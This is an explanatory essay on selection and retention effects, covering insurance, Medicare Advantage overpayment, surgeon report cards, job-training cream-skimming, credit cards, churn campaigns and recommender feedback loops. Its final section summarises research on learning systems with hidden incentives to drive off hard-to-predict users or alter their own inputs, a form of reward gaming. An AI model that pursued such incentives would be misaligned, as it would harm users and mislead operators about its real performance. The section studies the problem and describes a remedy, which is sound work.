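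Finkelstein and McGarry's *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006) found both kinds of selection in the American market for long-term care insurance, which covers costs such as nursing homes. The paper used a 1995 survey that asked older people how likely they were to enter a nursing home within five years. It found adverse selection, since people who thought this more likely were more often insured and did enter nursing homes more often, even after accounting for insurers' own assessment of each person's risk. But people who used more preventive health care or always wore a seat belt were also more likely to be insured, and they were less likely to enter a nursing home.

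The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the insured were no more likely than others to use a nursing home. The insurer had one group of customers who were riskier than it expected and another who were safer, but if it looked only at the average, it might conclude that customers had no private information about their risk.

Selection was advantageous overall in the market for Medigap, private insurance that pays some of the costs left to patients by Medicare, the American public programme for older people. Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008), in *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, found that among people of the same age, sex and state, those with Medigap had medical costs about 4,000 dollars lower than those without. Insurers may not refuse people or charge them more for poor health when they first become eligible at 65 or older, so the sick might have been expected to buy more of it.

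When Fang and colleagues compared people in similar health, those with Medigap spent about 2,000 dollars *more*. Some of this could be moral hazard, since the policy makes care cheaper for the patient, and some could be adverse selection on health problems that the data missed. But the buyers were healthier overall, which lowered their spending by more than these two effects raised it. These figures cover all medical spending, including what Medicare paid, so they don't show what the buyers cost the Medigap insurers.

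A trait causes advantageous selection only if people who have more of it are both more likely to buy insurance and cheaper to insure. In the survey data that Fang and colleagues used, cognitive ability met both conditions and was particularly important. One plausible reason is that many older people find Medicare and its supplements hard to understand, so those who work out that they need Medigap tend to be sharper and healthier. Income, education, expected lifespan and how far ahead people planned their finances also contributed. Caution does not explain the Medigap result, because people who disliked risk bought more Medigap but were not especially healthy.

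The link between coverage and risk also differs across other insurance markets. Fang and colleagues cite research in which American men with life insurance had lower death rates than those without it. Young French drivers with comprehensive car insurance had about as many accidents as those with the legal minimum. At an Israeli insurer, new customers who chose a low deductible had more accidents than those who chose a higher one.

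An operator therefore needs to know why people are eager, because eagerness alone doesn't show whether they will be costly. An insurer that treated every keen applicant for long-term care insurance as a bad risk would turn away the cautious people who keep its costs down. Its advertisements could also change the mix of applicants. Those about the fear of ending up in a nursing home might attract people who expect to need one, while those about planning ahead might attract cautious people.

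## Choosing people for whom the formula pays too much

Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan sorted themselves by deciding whether a policy was worth its price. In many public programmes, the customer pays little or nothing, and a government pays an agent, such as an insurer or training centre, according to a formula. The agent then has more say in who enrols, and it gains most from people for whom the formula pays more than they cost.

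Governments try to prevent this through *risk adjustment*, which means paying a provider more for people whose recorded traits predict higher costs. If the formula captured every trait that mattered, all patients would be equally profitable and providers would have no reason to choose among them. But real formulas cover only some traits, so people with the same recorded traits bring in the same payment even when their true costs differ. The provider therefore profits most from people who cost less than the formula predicts. Similarly, when a formula adjusts a measure of results, such as a surgeon's death rate, for how ill the patients were, the provider does best with people who are more likely to do well than their records suggest.

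### Two cancer patients with the same score

Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, use three equally common types of patient to explain the problem. One has no recorded illness and costs 5 a year (in thousands of dollars, say). The other two have cancer on their records, so the formula gives them the same score. One of these is in remission and costs 6, while the other is having chemotherapy and costs 13.

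A government that ignores health pays 8 for each person, the average cost of all three. A government that adjusts for cancer pays 5 for the healthy person and 9.5 for each cancer patient.

| | No recorded illness | Cancer in remission | Cancer under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Flat payment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Overpayment | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
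| Overpayment | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

Under the flat payment, an insurer wants the healthy person, and the government overpays by 3. Under risk adjustment, the insurer wants the patient in remission, and the government overpays by 3.5. Insurers no longer avoid everyone with a cancer diagnosis, but the government loses more. Brown and colleagues assume that attracting a healthy person costs the insurer 1 and attracting a patient in remission costs 2, so the insurer's profit also falls, from 2 to 1.5.

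If the two cancer patients cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment under risk adjustment would be only 2.5, and the formula would save money. The result therefore depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score. In the Medicare data that Brown and colleagues used, costs varied more at higher scores. The whole payment for someone with half the average score was at most 3,500 dollars, so the government could not overpay by more than that. But an insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of people with five times the average score would receive over 9,000 dollars too much for each of the others. Thomas Scully, who ran the agency in charge of Medicare from 2001 to 2003, later likewise argued that insurers now look for patients who bring in 50,000 dollars, because no insurer can make an 8,000 dollar profit on a member for whom Medicare pays only 8,000.

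### Medicare Advantage before and after 2004

Older Americans can get their Medicare benefits from the traditional public programme, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or from a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed sum for each member. The plans must accept everyone in their area who applies. Until 2004 the sum depended mainly on where members lived and on factors such as age and sex, which explained about 1 per cent of the variation in people's costs. Medicare then began phasing in a score based on about seventy categories of disease, which explained about 11 per cent. Earlier research suggested that insurers could predict at least 20 to 25 per cent, so they could still favour people they expected to cost less than Medicare would pay for them.

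Brown and colleagues used data from 1994 to 2006 to compare people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. For the years before 2004, they calculated the score each person would have had under the new formula.

- **Risk scores.** Before the change, people who switched had scores about 0.31 points lower than those who stayed, when the average was about 1.1. Afterwards the gap narrowed by about a third.
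- **Costs given the score.** Before the change, people who switched cost about as much as the new score would have predicted. Afterwards they cost about 1,200 dollars a year less than that, relative to those who stayed.
- **Total costs.** Before the change, people who switched had cost about 2,850 dollars a year less than those who stayed. This gap did not narrow.

Judging by their risk scores, the plans' new members thus looked sicker than earlier ones, but they were no more expensive relative to people who stayed in traditional Medicare. If the same kinds of people had kept joining, the new formula would have removed most of the overpayment due to selection. The rise in scores is only marginally significant in the main analysis, though it is clearer without the top 1 per cent of scores, for which the formula paid too little.

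The effect on total overpayment is harder to measure, because plans did not report their members' costs and Medicare raised its payment rates at about the same time. Using death rates as a stand-in for costs, Brown and colleagues estimate that selection added about $317 a year per member to the overpayment. Their earlier draft, *How does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (2011), stated that overpayments rose after the reform and totaled $30 billion in 2006. The published version's summary is more cautious and reports no evidence that overpayments fell on net.

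Plans that cannot refuse applicants can still influence who applies. The formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer into one category, although breast cancer costs about 1,900 dollars a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After 2004, women in this category became more likely to join a private plan, but men did not. Targeted advertising could explain this, since insurers have detailed records of what their members cost, but Brown and colleagues could not establish how the plans attracted these women. Plans can also change what they charge for particular services. *Service-level Selection*, a working paper on the same reform, found that copayments rose most for services that unprofitable members needed, which led some of those members to leave. It estimates that this shifted 5.2 billion dollars of costs to the federal government.

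Selection can also make the formula less accurate over time. Medicare calculates its payments from the costs of people in traditional Medicare. If the cheaper patients with a certain disease move to private plans, the remaining patients cost more on average, and the next update raises the payment for that disease.

Brown and colleagues cite two analyses of the years just after the study. One found less selection in 2007 and 2008 than in the three years before, and the other found about the same amount. Selection may have weakened because Medicare had by then raised its payments to 13 or 14 per cent above the cost of traditional Medicare, even for a plan with average members. In the example, raising all payments by a fifth would stop selection, but only because the government would be overpaying for everyone. A plan would then earn 4.8 by accepting all three patients and 3.4 by seeking out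 the one in remission.

### Healthier members and fuller records

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, publishes the most detailed current estimates. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend 76 billion dollars, or 14 per cent, more on plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection adds 57 billion dollars and coding intensity adds 22 billion, while other features of the payment system reduce the total by about 3 billion.

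*Favourable selection* means that people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join a plan. *Coding intensity* means that plans record more diagnoses for the same people, which raises their scores. For example, a plan might record diabetes with complications where a doctor in traditional Medicare would record only diabetes. A plan could be overpaid for coding even if its members were a random sample of the population, so better control of coding would not remove the overpayment due to selection.

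The effects of coding and favourable selection have also changed differently over time. In its 2025 report, MedPAC projected that Medicare would pay 20 per cent too much that year. It has since lowered the figure to 17 per cent, almost entirely because it now estimates a smaller effect from coding. A new version of the formula, fully in force in 2026, has reduced that effect further. MedPAC still expects plan members' scores to be about 10 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, but Medicare cuts the scores by 5.9 per cent, which leaves an excess of about 4 per cent. Favourable selection added between 9 and 11 per cent in every year from 2015 to 2023, even though the plans' share of eligible people was growing. That share reached 55 per cent in 2025.

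MedPAC measures selection by comparing what people cost traditional Medicare before they joined a plan with what their scores predicted. The plan could not yet have affected their care or their recorded diagnoses. MedPAC then estimates how the difference changes in later years. For 2023, it found that plan members would have cost 91 per cent of what their scores predicted, so Medicare paid about 10 per cent too much for them.

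Plans did not necessarily choose all of these people deliberately. Some people use less care for reasons unrelated to their health, and they may mind a plan's restrictions less. MedPAC's 57 billion dollars measures how much the formula overpays for the people who join, whatever their reason. MedPAC has also found favourable selection among people with high scores as well as low ones, so plans do not attract only people who look healthy.

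Critics have questioned whether findings about people who switch apply to those who join a plan as soon as they qualify for Medicare, and so have no earlier costs in the traditional programme. MedPAC replies that two recent studies of such people found even more selection than it had found among switchers. Critics also object that Medicare's spending projections include people with only hospital cover, who cannot join a plan. MedPAC repeated its basic comparison without them, and the result changed by no more than one percentage point in any year except the pandemic years 2020 and 2021.

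The industry's objections have focused on coding. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which puts coding intensity at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* (2026) quotes an industry statement that MedPAC's estimates are inaccurate and leave out the programme's value. But even if coding added nothing, MedPAC's other figures would imply an overpayment of about 54 billion dollars.

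Plans' bids are further evidence that selection and coding have a large effect. If neither existed, plans would have to be providing care for 28 per cent less than traditional Medicare to bid as low as they do. The recent studies that MedPAC reviewed found savings of only 12 to 16 per cent.

MedPAC estimates that the extra payments raise premiums by about 175 dollars a year for everyone in Medicare, including those who stay in the traditional programme. Plan members get some of the money back through lower charges and extras such as dental care.

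### Surgeons with published death rates

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The state adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards that November.

Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons can turn patients down. A surgeon who has examined a patient also knows more than the state can learn from the records. Even if the formula is fair on average, a cautious surgeon may still worry, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation far more easily than a few lucky survivals can improve it. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

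Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, both for bypass patients and for people hospitalized with a heart attack. Because surgeons could choose their bypass patients but had no control over who had a heart attack, the heart-attack patients served as a *reference population*, a fixed group on which researchers can measure results whoever gets the operation.

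After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by their hospital use in the year before surgery. Heart-attack patients did not become healthier. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, and earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with similar improvements. But deaths among heart-attack patients as a whole did not fall, and may have risen slightly. Dranove and colleagues conclude that bypass patients did better because surgeons operated on healthier people.

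Among the sicker heart-attack patients, those who had also been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points relative to other states (the average among all heart-attack patients was 9.4 per cent). Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points (the average was 5.5 per cent). Deaths rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but showed no clear change in another.

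These patients also received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens an artery with a balloon, although the report cards did not cover angioplasty. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive treatment of very ill people. Another change in the two states' heart care could have contributed, but sicker patients still had worse results when the researchers compared the two states only with three neighbouring states.

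The report cards had some benefits. Healthier heart-attack patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sickest patients, which suggests the report cards helped some of them find better care. The data cover at most four years after the report cards began, and Dranove and colleagues note that surgeons might later improve their skills or, if their results were poor, stop operating. They conclude only that these report cards did harm in the short run.

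### Training centres paid for placements

The formula for job-training centres under the JTPA was based on how many trainees had jobs when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and how much those with jobs were earning. The federal government gave the states a statistical model for adjusting each centre's targets to its local economy and the characteristics of its trainees. A centre could still gain by choosing people who were more employable than their records suggested. A successful centre could increase its regular budget by as much as 20 to 30 per cent.

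*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reviews the evidence that centres selected such people. In Tennessee in 1987, 70.7 per cent of trainees found jobs, but researchers estimated that only 61.6 per cent would have if eligible people had taken part at random. The centres may not have caused all of this difference, because people also choose whether to apply. A study of four other centres found that not having heard of the programme was an important reason why the least educated people seldom took part. But it also found signs of cream-skimming at the last step, where staff had the most influence. Among accepted applicants, those who were black, had not finished high school, came from poorer families or had not worked recently were less likely to be enrolled.

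Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead favoured applicants with low expected earnings. Heckman and colleagues attribute this to a wish to help the neediest. The caseworkers also had little to lose personally, because a centre could not pay out its award as staff bonuses. The centre in Cook County, Illinois, wrote performance targets into its contracts with training providers and set them much higher than its own. Its staff strongly emphasised placing many people in jobs at low cost.

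Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, conclude from a wider survey that performance systems led to cream-skimming but did not make training more effective. Heckman and colleagues report in their later book that centres also timed enrolments and departures in ways that would raise their measured performance. Like intensive coding in Medicare Advantage, this can change the record without changing who gets the service.

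The people passed over lost whatever they would have gained from training. Heckman and colleagues estimated this gain using an experiment that gave training to a random subset of accepted applicants and refused it to the rest. They compared the two groups' earnings over the next 18 months at each point in the distribution, assuming that training did not change how people ranked by earnings. Among women, the bottom fifth earned nothing with or without training. Most of the others gained a modest amount, which was about the same whether they would otherwise have earned fairly little or fairly much.

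Women with good prospects and women with middling prospects gained similar amounts from training, so a centre that chose the former lost little of the total benefit. Serving only the bottom fifth would have achieved very little, at least over 18 months. On some measures, however, women on welfare gained more from training than other women did, and centres had a reason to avoid them because they tended to earn less.

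## Who stays and who leaves

Adverse retention can make the population worse even if the same kinds of people arrive every year. A change in the law caused adverse retention among American credit card customers.

### Credit cards that riskier borrowers keep

Card issuers learn about their customers after the account opens. When a borrower turned out to be riskier than expected, an issuer could raise the interest rate. Nelson found that about half of all accounts carrying debt had at least one such increase a year. The CARD Act of 2009 restricted these increases from February 2010, and they almost stopped.

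Nelson compared how issuers priced risk visible when an account opened with how they priced risk that emerged later. He measured both kinds of risk with credit scores, where a higher score means a safer borrower. Before the Act, borrowers with scores 10 points lower paid interest rates about 0.30 percentage points higher, whether their scores were low from the start or fell later. After the Act, they paid 0.26 points more if their scores were low at the start, but only 0.07 points more if their scores fell later.

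Suppose two people open cards with scores of 700, and then one person's score rises to 750 while the other's falls to 650. At the later prices, the rate on the first person's existing card falls by only 0.35 percentage points, and the second's rises by the same amount. On a new card, the first would pay 1.3 points less than at the start and the second 1.3 points more. The safer borrower therefore saves almost a full point by leaving, and the riskier one saves as much by staying.

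Borrowers responded as these prices would suggest. Compared with the years before the Act, those who had become safer were more likely to stop borrowing on their card, and those who had become riskier were less likely to. For each percentage point by which issuers underpriced the new risk, the chance that a borrower would stop in a given quarter fell by 0.7 percentage points. (Stopping includes paying off the debt as well as closing the account.)

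The Act took effect soon after a severe recession, so a simple comparison of borrowers before and after it could mislead. Nelson therefore estimated a model of the market from data before the Act and then added the Act's price restrictions. In the model, issuers can no longer reward customers who prove safer than their scores suggest, so these customers pay rates closer to everyone else's. Among people with scores below 660, over 30 per cent of the safest borrowers face a new price higher than borrowing is worth to them.

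Yet consumers gained overall. Nelson estimates an average lifetime gain of about 600 dollars per person for those with scores below 660 and over 1,000 dollars for those with higher scores. Much of this came out of lenders' profits, but consumers gained more than lenders lost. Most of the rest came from a form of insurance, because borrowers could keep a good rate if their finances got worse. Insurance explains nearly all of the gain among people with scores of 720 or more. The people with low scores who gained most had recently had better scores and kept the cards they had opened then. A young person with a low score who needed a first card did much worse.

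The terms were thus better for most borrowers, but the customers who stayed were worse for the lender. This result depended on the large profit margins that issuers had before the Act. When Nelson assumed that they had none, the market in his model collapsed, with every interest rate above 150 per cent, hardly anyone borrowing, and consumers losing between 100 and 600 dollars each. He also assumed that people's risk does not depend on how much they choose to borrow. If protection from rate increases leads people to borrow more, the gains would be smaller.

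### A retention rate that rises by itself

The share of customers who stay each year can change even if no customer becomes more or less loyal, so it is an unreliable sign of adverse retention. In *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management*, Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues (2017) give the example of a company with 500 "good" customers, of whom 70 per cent stay each year, and 500 "bad" ones, of whom 20 per cent stay.

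In the first year the company keeps 350 good customers and 100 bad ones, so its retention rate is 45 per cent. Because the remaining customers are mostly good, the rate rises to 59 per cent in the second year, 66 in the third and almost 70 in the fifth. By then only 84 of the 1,000 customers are left. A manager with a bonus for retention would have benefited from this rise without doing anything. New customers would pull the rate back down, so the manager would have a reason to stop recruiting them.

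### A successful test that shrinks the service

The gradual change in who remains can also make a harmful decision look good at first. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) analyses a mathematical model of a service that recommends things such as videos, and uses no data from real users.

One unit of new users arrives in each period (a unit could be a million people). Half belong to a high segment, for whom the recommendations work well, and half to a low segment. Recommendation quality is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of suggested videos that a user watches. It starts at 0.75 for the high segment and 0.25 for the low one. Half of each segment is also patient and half impatient, which the service cannot see. At the end of each period, a user leaves for good with probability

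(1 − quality) × (1 − patience)

where patience is 0.75 or 0.25. A patient user in the high segment leaves with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or one in 16, and so stays for 16 periods on average.

The population stops changing when as many users of each type leave as arrive. The number of users of each type then equals the number who arrive per period multiplied by their average stay. A quarter of a unit of each type arrives each period, and patient users in the high segment stay 16 periods on average, so there are 4 units of them.

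A developer now introduces an algorithm that raises quality for the low segment from 0.25 to 0.4375 and lowers it for the high segment from 0.75 to about 0.703.

| | Average stay, old | Users, old | Average stay, new | Users, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High segment, patient | 16.0 | 4.00 | 13.5 | 3.37 |
| High segment, impatient | 5.3 | 1.33 | 4.5 | 1.12 |
| Low segment, patient | 5.3 | 1.33 | 7.1 | 1.78 |
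| Low segment, impatient | 1.8 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| All users | 7.1 | 7.11 | 6.9 | 6.86 |

The developer first tries the algorithm for one period on a random sample of existing users, 75 per cent of whom are in the high segment. Average quality in the test is 0.75 × 0.703 + 0.25 × 0.4375, or 0.637, compared with 0.625 under the old algorithm. The share of users who leave also falls, from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent. Both measures improve, so the developer adopts the new algorithm for everyone.

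The high segment then slowly shrinks to 65.5 per cent of users. Average quality settles at 0.655 × 0.703 + 0.345 × 0.4375, or 0.611, lower than before the change. The population falls by 3.5 per cent, from 7.11 to 6.86 units. The treatment part of the change in quality is +0.034 and the selection part is −0.048. The short test misses the selection part because the mix of users has not had time to change.

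Randomization does not help with this. The test correctly measures what the algorithm does to existing users in one period, but it counts every departure equally. If everyone had the new algorithm in that period, it would keep 0.125 units of low-segment users who would otherwise have left and lose 0.094 units of high-segment users who would otherwise have stayed. The users it keeps stay for another 4.7 periods on average, while those it loses would have stayed for another 9. Multiplying each group's size by its remaining time gives a gain of 0.59 units and a loss of 0.84, so the population falls by 0.25 units in the long run.

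A somewhat longer test might not reveal the problem either, because the population grows for two periods and does not fall below its old level until the seventh. If users decide once a month whether to stay, the loss takes about seven months to appear. Ma notes that even a published 150-day trial of a recommendation algorithm may have been too short for the system to settle.

The reversal requires the low segment's percentage improvement to be more than nine times the high segment's percentage loss (here, 75 per cent against 6.25). Ma also assumes that the number of new users stays the same whatever the quality, and that people can leave freely. A service that changes its algorithm every few weeks may never settle. The new algorithm is worse only for an operator that wants as many users as possible or the highest average quality, and would suit one that wanted to serve the low segment better.

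### Campaigns to keep customers

Companies also try to influence who leaves, often by predicting which customers are most likely to go and sending them a gift or discount. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, argues that these may be the wrong customers to target, because an offer is useful only if it changes what the customer does.

In a hypothetical example, a company can afford to send 1,000 offers and has three kinds of customers.

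| | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Customers saved by 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed up | 60% | 59% | 10 |
| Undecided | 30% | 18% | 120 |
| Settled | 5% | 8% | −30 |

A company that chooses customers by their risk of leaving sends the offers to the fed-up ones and saves 10 of them. A manager whose bonus depends on how many of the contacted customers stay would choose the settled ones, because 92 per cent of them stay. The company would then lose 30 people it could have kept by doing nothing. The best choice is the undecided customers, although they are neither the most likely to leave nor the most likely to stay.

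Ascarza tested this idea with data from two field experiments, which the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* summarizes. A North American membership organization added a gift to its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered extra credit to customers who topped up their accounts. Each sent its offer to a random subset of customers. Ascarza used the results to predict how much the offer would change each customer's chance of leaving, then compared different ways of choosing whom to contact. Choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer instead of their risk of leaving reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave.

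An offer can drive people away by making them think about a service they had been paying for out of habit. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) studied a phone company that advised randomly chosen customers to switch to plans that would cost them less. Over the next three months, 10 per cent of these customers left, compared with 6 per cent of those who received no advice. According to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*, the customers most likely to leave were those whose use varied a lot or was falling, and those who often paid extra for exceeding their allowance. The advice apparently reminded some customers how much they were spending.

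Predictions of who will leave are also not very accurate. In a forecasting competition described by Ascarza and colleagues, the 10 per cent of customers with the highest predicted risk were about twice as likely to leave as the average customer. But only about 2 per cent of all customers left, so about 96 per cent of the high-risk group would have stayed anyway. A retention campaign aimed at this group would spend most of its money on people who do not need persuading, and it may lead some of them to reconsider staying.

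Waiting until customers ask to cancel avoids the guesswork, but it teaches them that threatening to leave earns a discount. The company then keeps more of the customers who bargain, at lower prices, and a manager rewarded for the number of cancellations prevented has no incentive to stop this. Even customers who respond well to an offer may cost more to keep than they are worth. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* therefore describes a method that ranks customers by how much profit an offer would add after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns using this method were significantly more profitable than those using competing methods.

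### When the system adapts to those who remain

In Ma's model, the developer changes the algorithm once. Many developers instead retrain their systems regularly on data from current users, so people who leave also stop influencing the system. If a speech recognizer makes more mistakes with a certain accent, speakers with that accent may stop using it. The next version is then trained on fewer recordings of them and may serve them even less well. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues gave an early mathematical account of this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018).

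In one of their examples, the service has a single setting on a scale. Group A wants it at −1 and group B wants it at +1. Each user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the one they want. The system minimizes average dissatisfaction among current users by choosing the average of the settings they want. A fraction *e*^(−dissatisfaction) of each group stays for the next round, and the same number of new users joins each group.

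When the two groups are equal in size, the setting is 0, everyone's dissatisfaction is 1, and about 37 per cent of each group stays. If group A instead makes up 51 per cent of users, the setting moves to −0.02, and 38.3 per cent of group A stays but only 35.3 per cent of group B. Even after new users have joined, group A's lead has grown by about 10 per cent. It keeps growing until the system serves almost nobody but group A.

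The reward improves throughout, as average dissatisfaction falls from 1 when the groups are equal to 0.36 when group A makes up 90 per cent of users and the setting is −0.8. For the members of group B who remain, dissatisfaction is then 3.24. The system does not choose settings in order to drive anyone away, though a learner that planned ahead might.

The loop does not always amplify a small lead, because equal numbers of newcomers pull the groups back towards equal size. If people were twice as sensitive to dissatisfaction, only about 14 per cent of each group would stay each round. Newcomers would then make up most of the users, and a small lead would shrink by about a third each round. The danger is therefore greater when well-served users stay for a long time.

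Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a system that sorted items into two classes for two equally large groups. The system initially found a single rule that worked well for both groups. Small random differences in accuracy then made one group slightly smaller, and the system began to favour the other. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on people. They built text-completion systems from 366,361 tweets in two varieties of American English, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English, and varied the share of each in the training data. A thousand online workers used the systems to copy out tweets in one variety or the other, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate who would stay over time. They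 compared ordinary training with a method that gives more weight to the largest errors, without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. For users writing African-American English, this method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70 to 85 per cent, with a slight loss for the other users.

This is weaker evidence than a record of real departures, because the workers only said what they would do, and the researchers chose which language variety the workers typed and simulated what happened over time. The method can also mistake errors in the data for a neglected group, since both produce large losses.

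### Fairness rules and the reasons people leave

Groups may shrink at different rates even when the system is required to treat them equally. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, examined rules that hold both groups to the same cutoff score, approve the same share of each, or wrongly approve the same share of each group's unqualified people. If people leave because of errors, one group's share of the population can keep falling under any of these rules, because each equalizes something other than the error rate that makes people leave.

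Small differences in departure rates have large effects over time. Suppose equal numbers of two groups arrive each month, and 10 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other leave each month. The first group stays twice as long on average and ends up as two-thirds of the population. In simulations with invented data, Zhang and colleagues found that one group could come to dominate even when more of the other were arriving. A rule that equalized the groups' error rates kept their shares in line with arrivals.

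That rule works because the researchers assumed that errors drive people away. But loan applicants might leave because a lender refuses them, even correctly, and then the lender would need to equalize refusal rates. An operator has to know why people leave to choose the right rule, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that operators often don't know. Their test on real census income records also used assumed departures, because the records do not show anyone joining or leaving a service.

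Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, point out that equal shares are not enough, because a system could keep its groups in balance while all of them shrank to nothing. They aim for participation in every group to approach 100 per cent. Their method estimates how today's errors will affect who takes part later and plans a whole sequence of models, rather than finding the best model for each round separately. It kept more users than earlier methods did, though again only in simulations.

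Payments to stay can also favour one group by accident. Freund and Hssaine (2022), in *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement*, prove that this can happen even if everyone present in a given period is paid on the same terms. Suppose a delivery company pays every driver a 10-dollar bonus in odd weeks and nothing in even weeks. Some drivers quit after any week without a bonus, and others stay or leave regardless of bonuses. If 10 of the first kind join each week, there are 10 of them in odd weeks and 20 in even weeks, because those who join in an odd week stay for one more. Drivers of this kind receive an average of 3.33 dollars a week, while those who ignore bonuses receive 5. Freund and Hssaine find that a company can avoid this by drawing bonuses from the same distribution every week, and that in a large market this earns nearly as much as any policy that treats the groups equally.

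## Learning systems that change their own users

The developer in Ma's model changed the mix of users by choosing a new algorithm, but a system that keeps retraining on its current users can change the mix without anyone deciding to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs, including its users, caused by the algorithm's own behaviour.

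Suppose a news site rewards its recommendation system for predicting which articles people will click. The system is right 90 per cent of the time for readers with settled tastes and 50 per cent for readers with varied tastes. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If it improved by 5 percentage points for both groups, its overall accuracy would be 75 per cent. If half the readers with varied tastes left instead, its overall accuracy would rise to almost 77 per cent, although it would predict nobody's clicks any better.

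A recommender can change which people use it, which is a selection effect. For example, a site that promotes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderate ones. It can also change what the same people like, which is a treatment effect. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a false story even once makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes people more interested in similar stories. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, so a rise in prediction accuracy does not show which has happened.

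Such shifts are not always harmful. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is what its operator wants. The news site's operator, however, wanted better predictions for its existing readers.

### How a training method can reveal an incentive

Whether a system learns to drive users away depends on how it is trained as well as on its reward. Krueger and colleagues use three terms for this:

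- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way.

The news site's system has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict, because its predictions would be more accurate without them. This incentive is usually hidden from a system that learns only from the latest click, because a reader's departure affects the accuracy of later predictions. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may not pursue it, for example because it cannot learn which articles make people leave.

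Krueger and colleagues built a simple program to test which training methods reveal such an incentive. At each step, the program predicts two numbers. Both vary randomly around 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A program that always predicts 0 has an average squared error of 1 on each number, or 2 in total. If it always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its error on that number rises to 1.25, but its error on the first number is 0 from the next step onwards, so its total error falls to 1.25. The program has made its task easier by making one prediction worse, much as a recommender might by showing articles that put off unpredictable readers.

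Programs with ordinary training passed the test by predicting values near 0. Ordinary training reduces the error at the current step, where a prediction of 0.5 only increases it. It does not connect that prediction with its benefit one step later.

The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a second process that compared the programs after a set number of steps and replaced the worst fifth, judged by their latest error, with copies of the best fifth. A program that happened to predict more than 0.5 had an easier task by then, so the outer loop tended to copy it. The error measure had not changed, but programs now often failed the test. Failures were more common when copying was more frequent and when there were more programs, because a larger group was more likely to include one that found this strategy by chance.

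A company could create an outer loop by accident. If it ran several versions of a recommender and kept the most accurate one at the end of each month, it could favour a version whose unpredictable readers had left, even if each version learned only from the latest click.

Training can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earned it 0.5 more in the current round but reduced its reward by 1 in the next. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, so cooperating counted as a failure. It would show that the agent had learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions. Outer loops again produced many failures. Q-learning, a standard method, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without an outer loop, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. The agent usually repeated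 its previous choice, so when it cooperated, its reward often included the benefit of having cooperated the round before. This made cooperation seem more rewarding than it was.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It runs several learners in separate copies of the same environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner placed there benefits. The learner that caused the change no longer gets better results from it, so the outer loop is less likely to duplicate that learner.

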